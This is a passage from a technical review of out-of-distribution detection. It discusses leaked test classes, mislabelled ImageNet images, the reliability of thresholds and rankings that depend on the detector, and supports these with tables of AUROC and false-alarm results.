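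*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as training outliers. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.858 and an FPR95 of 69.2%. The paper's method had a worse AUROC (0.808) but a better FPR95 (63.6%). The comparison doesn't include training without outliers, so it does not show whether they helped either method.

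Li and colleagues report how selected components transfer between outlier sets, but not how the oracle itself transfers. Training the oracle on each of their three sets and testing it on the other two could give a first answer, with six more results per encoder. This would take little extra computation because the features are already stored. The sets differ in how far they lie from ImageNet, so distance would remain a confounder unless the sets were matched on it.

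## Test sets, thresholds and rankings that do not carry over

An oracle probe is less informative when its test set is wrong about which inputs are unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Vishnu Bindu Balachandran, July 2026) documents such a case. Its audit began with a detector that appeared to fail on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, meaning it ranked an OOD document as more familiar than an ID one about two times in three.

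### A familiar class labelled OOD

The test set used memos as the OOD class. But the encoder, a document model called LayoutLMv3, had learned to recognise memos during fine-tuning, and the detector's reference data for familiar inputs included the training memos. Accepting memos was therefore correct, but each acceptance was scored as an error.

The detector switches off parts of the encoder in 25 patterns, uses 77 numbers to summarise how the output changes, and computes a Mahalanobis distance on those numbers. The leak also damaged ordinary scores on the encoder's features, though less severely. A leaked class need not score exactly 0.5, because it looks more familiar than the average ID class if it is near the centre of the reference data and less familiar if it is at the edge.

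Balachandran deleted the memos, fine-tuned the encoder again with five random seeds and repeated the test. The same detector scored 0.911 on them. The table also includes results for advertisements, which the original model had never trained on, and for two other classes, each tested after retraining without them. The supervised reader is a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples, similar to Li and colleagues' oracle.

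| OOD class | 77-number detector | Mahalanobis, encoder features | k-nearest neighbours, encoder features | Supervised reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, leaked | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos, after retraining | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| Advertisements | 0.936 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Scientific documents | 0.818 | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Posts about Mac hardware | 0.595 | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.882 |

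The last row comes from a second set of experiments, which used a text encoder and newsgroup posts. In both sets, retraining removed the class only from the fine-tuning data. The original pretraining data may well have included many memos.

### A test for leaked classes

Balachandran proposes a check that needs only stored features, because retraining a model for every suspect class takes a lot of compute. The check flags a test set when the supervised reader has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours has an AUROC below 0.65.

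Fine-tuning trains a model to separate its training classes, so the reader can pick out a leaked class almost perfectly. Label-free detectors still accept that class because the reference data contain it. A new class that is hard for those detectors tends to be harder for the reader too. The Mac posts, at 0.882, correctly pass the test.

The validation used four image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 20 settings, the "OOD" images came from classes that the network had trained on and were still in the reference data. The test flagged 18 of these settings. Another 20 settings used the same networks and classes but left those classes out of the reference data, and 12 more took their OOD images from a different dataset. The test passed 31 of these 32 clean settings. Leaving a class out of the reference data raised the better label-free AUROC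 from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. The network did not change, which is strong evidence that the reference data cause the effect.

Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats, whose features lie at the edge of the ID data. The one false alarm came from testing the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 on CIFAR-10, the pair in which Fort and colleagues found vans in both datasets. When Balachandran ran the test on 24 standard dataset pairs, it again flagged only that pair. Benchmarks that take their outliers from a separate dataset seem to avoid this mistake.

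The 52 settings share four networks, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent settings would be. More awkwardly, the test barely catches the leak that inspired it. On the encoder features, where Balachandran recommends running the test, the better label-free score for the leaked memos averaged 0.64, and the test flagged the memos for only two of the five seeds.

The test also relies on fine-tuning to make a leaked class easy to detect. If the encoder was not trained on the ID classes, contaminated reference data may not produce a near-perfect supervised score. A team with labelled reference data would do better to compare the class lists directly.

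### Signals that are easier to read with labels

With the leak removed, Balachandran compared the supervised reader with label-free detectors in 19 clean settings across three architectures and seven datasets. The reader's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. It beat every label-free detector in eleven of the twelve settings with the fullest results. In the other, a test on news articles, it scored 0.918 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.940. The reader used the 77 numbers, while Mahalanobis distance used the encoder's features, which may hold information that the 77 numbers lack.

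"Not detectable" overstates the problem, because the median gap between the reader and the best label-free score across those twelve settings is only 0.043. The gap is 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.287 for the Mac posts.

Balachandran withdraws an earlier claim that the gap grows as outliers come closer to the ID data. The reported correlation was −0.79, but closeness was measured by a detector's AUROC, so part of the correlation came from the measure itself. With distances from an independent encoder, the correlation was −0.035. Zhang and colleagues sorted their ImageNet sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them, which carries a similar risk.

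### Unfamiliar images in the ID data

The opposite labelling error, OOD images among the ID data, occurs in ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* starts from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any ImageNet class. Annotators examined each image using reverse image search and a description from a language model. They found that 655 show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 contain an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous.

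The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. A perfect detector would flag all of them, and a standard benchmark would count them toward the 5% of ID images a detector may reject. They are a very hard test set, and no combination of classifier and detector in the study had an FPR95 below 51%. One reason is that they came through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on a difference in dataset style. People had also already mistaken them for an ImageNet class, so typical OOD inputs should be easier.

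### What "unseen" means for a pretrained encoder

An input can be absent from the reference data and still resemble many images from the encoder's pretraining. This overlap probably makes a detector look better than it is, because a class that appears only in the pretraining data may form a distinct cluster that is easy to flag. The memo leak has the opposite effect, since a test class that also appears in the reference data makes the detector look worse than it is.

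Balachandran's clean settings offer weak evidence of this. For classes that the CIFAR-10 networks had trained on but the reference data excluded, the better label-free AUROC was between 0.990 and 0.998. On CIFAR-100 images, which were not in the fine-tuning data, it was 0.926 for one network and 0.970 for the other. The images also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect.

Li and colleagues suspected the same effect when encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K did well on outliers from that collection. But *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, checked whether ImageNet-21K pretraining helps more with OOD classes that the collection contains, and found no substantial difference. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that CLIP pretraining often improved results only slightly, if at all, over training on ImageNet-1K alone. CLIP's web images surely cover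 many of the test classes, so exposure alone does not seem to be enough. Training on many fine-grained labels may matter more.

Overlap between the test set and the encoder's pretraining data matters more for some applications than others. An app for holiday photographs will mostly receive objects that are common on the web, so a test is fair even if the encoder was trained on such objects. A laboratory looking for a new pathogen needs to know how the detector handles things nobody had recorded when the encoder was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

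*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) avoids the problem by testing only networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which excludes most of the strongest encoders. Test classes with known discovery dates, such as Fort and colleagues' bacteria, are a better option where they exist, provided that they were also discovered after the encoder's pretraining data were collected.

### Heads that predict a threshold

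Even with a sound test set, a team must still choose a threshold, ideally without labelled outliers. Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *FoMo-X*, trained a head to choose one. They began with FoMo-0D, a frozen transformer that looks for outliers in tables of numbers. It takes a sample of normal rows and a new row, and outputs an outlier score for the new row without training on that table. It learned this from simulated tables, in which normal rows come from Gaussian clusters and outliers come from wider versions of the same clusters.

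Klüttermann and colleagues attached small heads to the frozen features and trained them on similar simulations. These diagnostic heads describe the detector or its output; they are not OOD scores and do not change FoMo-0D's own outlier score. The table shows how closely each head's predictions matched the true values in rank order, on simulated tabular datasets and on a benchmark of 47 real ones.

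| What the head predicts | Rank correlation, simulated data | Rank correlation, real data |
|---|---|---|
| The best threshold | about 0.95 | about 0.60 |
| The detector's own AUROC | about 0.95 | about −0.01 |
| How much the score varies when random units are switched off | about 0.99 | at least 0.90 on most tables |

The head that predicts the detector's accuracy outputs only noise on real data. Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that it had learned regularities of the simulator. That makes sense, because AUROC depends on the outliers, but the head's context contains only normal rows. In the simulations, the outliers are always generated the same way, so the normal rows are enough to guess how hard the outliers will be to detect. The last head's target is easier to predict because it is a property of the frozen network's response to one input.

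The predicted thresholds were also usually too low on real data, which would flag too many inputs. The target was the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of outliers caught. This threshold depends on how common outliers are. For example, if normal rows have scores from N(0,1) and outliers from N(2,1), with higher meaning more unusual, the best threshold is about 0.84 when half the rows are outliers and 1.95 when only 5% are. The simulated tables contain equal numbers of normal rows and outliers, so rarer outliers in the real tables could explain the bias, though Klüttermann and colleagues did not test this. A linear correction reduced the bias, but fitting one requires labelled outliers.

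### Verdicts that depend on the reference sample

Different reference examples can also change a detector's verdict on an input. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measure this by redrawing the reference data 200 times with replacement, keeping the number of examples per class fixed, and scoring the same input after each redraw. The standard deviation of these scores is the input's verdict instability, T.

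For a score based on the distance to the nearest class mean, there is a simple approximation. Let u be the direction from the mean of class c to the input, C_c the covariance of that class and n_c its number of reference examples. Redrawing the examples moves the class mean at random, with covariance C_c/n_c. Only movement along u changes the distance noticeably, so

T ≈ √(uᵀ C_c u / n_c)

Lee and Kang use a slightly longer formula because their score also has a term for the distance to the overall mean. With nothing fitted, it explains between 82% and 97% of the variation in measured instability across their datasets. If the score is roughly Gaussian under redrawing, the probability that a new sample reverses the verdict is

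Φ(−|S − λ| / T)

DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, has between 80 and 4,693 reference images per class. Suppose an input's score is 0.1 from the threshold and its class has a standard deviation of 3 in the relevant direction:

| Reference images in the class | T | Chance that the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.335 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.150 | 25% |
| 4,693 | 0.044 | 1% |

Verdicts on a rare skin condition can be far less reliable than verdicts on a common one, even when the scores are equally close to the threshold. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, the share of variation explained on DermaMNIST fell from 92% to 28%.

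An OOD score is a poor guide to whether a verdict would change with a different sample. Far-OOD inputs tend to lie in directions in which the ID classes vary little, so their scores hardly change with the sample. Setting aside the inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distances as doubtful therefore leaves verdicts that are less stable than those left by setting inputs aside at random, by 3.9% on CIFAR-100, 3.2% on ImageNet and 13.1% on DermaMNIST. The verdicts to recheck are those close to the threshold relative to T. A stable verdict can still be wrong, because instability measures only the effect of the sample.

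The formula does not apply to a trained head, but a team can retrain the head on redrawn features. Barkley and colleagues' diffusion model trains in two minutes, so retraining it 200 times takes less than seven hours on one GPU, and a linear head would take much less time.

### Rankings that depend on the encoder

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares 17 closed-form scores on five classifiers. Its own score, also called CORE, splits a feature vector into the part along the predicted class's weight vector and the remainder. It then rescales the energy score and the cosine between the remainder and its usual direction for that class, and adds the two. ComboOOD adds together Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight OOD sets per classifier. The ID data is CIFAR-100 in the first two columns and ImageNet in the next three.

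| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.744 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.772 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.448 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.809 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.712 |
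| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.808 |

ComboOOD is the best score on both CIFAR-100 networks but one of the weaker ones on ImageNet. Nearest neighbours falls below chance on ViT-B, mainly because the ImageNet tests used only about 13 reference images per class, while the CIFAR-100 tests used the whole training set. With all of ImageNet's training images, it reaches 0.778. CORE has the highest average, 0.849 against 0.836 for Mahalanobis++, but their worst results are nearly the same.

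Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of a particular network with a particular detector explained another 21%, far more than the network or the detector did on its own. SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, ranked only about fifth on a typical network. Recipes that made the classifier more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 did not generally improve detection.

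Some detectors' scores partly reflect whether the classifier is right. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677. For nearest neighbours, the corresponding figures were 0.891 and 0.840. A new training recipe that changes which images the classifier gets wrong can therefore change how detectors rank.

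*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) finds that the ranking of scores also changes with the distance of the shift. On a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on feature geometry did best on more distant ones. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, reconstruction and residual scores did best on the more distant sets. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) similarly reports that the best of five zero-shot detectors changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings.

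Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model to predict which detectors suit an encoder from the geometry of its ID features, so that a team could choose one without OOD data. They trained the model on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. Its shortlists closed 51% to 84% of the gap between always using the best single detector and making the ideal choice. But this measure counts only the best detector in each shortlist, and the shortlists contained about four to six detectors on average. A team without OOD data would not know which one to pick, so the practical gain is probably smaller.

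### Checks before relying on a detector

If future outliers are unknown, the test should hold out whole kinds of shift, not just individual examples. A head trained on outliers should be trained on all but one kind and tested on the held-out kind, repeating this for each kind. Settings such as a noise level or a loss weight should also be chosen without the held-out kind. Choosing these settings is the main way test data can leak into heads trained without outliers.

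Results should include the worst case as well as the average, because an average can hide a weakness. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* found that some models good at the difficult task of separating near-OOD images were vulnerable to images from very different distributions. The worst of many noisy results tends to look worse than the true minimum, so results should also include the number of tests and the uncertainty of each.

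Thresholds need to be set on ID data that was not used to fit the detector. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that thresholds set on training data produced 1.94 times the intended rate of false alarms on new ID data, which would turn a 5% target into almost 10%. This can happen even when new inputs come from the same distribution, because the fitted statistics partly reflect chance variation in the training sample. For example, if a team estimates the mean and covariance of 512 perfectly Gaussian features from 50,000 images, a Mahalanobis threshold that flags 5% of those images will flag about 7% of new ones. If the team has only 5,000 images, a threshold set the same way will flag more than half of new ones.

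One way to set the false-alarm rate is to score n fresh ID inputs and put the threshold at the k-th lowest score. The next ID input's score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 intervals between and beyond those scores, so the chance of a false alarm is k/(n + 1). With 999 fresh inputs and k = 50, this is 5%.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on a trained detector of deliberately manipulated images. With a threshold set on 5,000 fresh images, the detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000, close enough to the 5% target for chance to explain the difference. Heavy noise and pixelation raised this rate. After the threshold was reset on images with the same defects, the rate was between 4.50% and 5.36% for all five kinds of change tested. A looser threshold will probably also accept more outliers, so the detection rate needs to be checked again after each adjustment.

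Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate, such as the 0.08% needed in the stream of 100,000 inputs described at the start, takes more data. Even with k = 1, it takes about 1,250 fresh ID inputs, and the actual rate could easily be double or half the target. A reliable threshold would need many times as many inputs.
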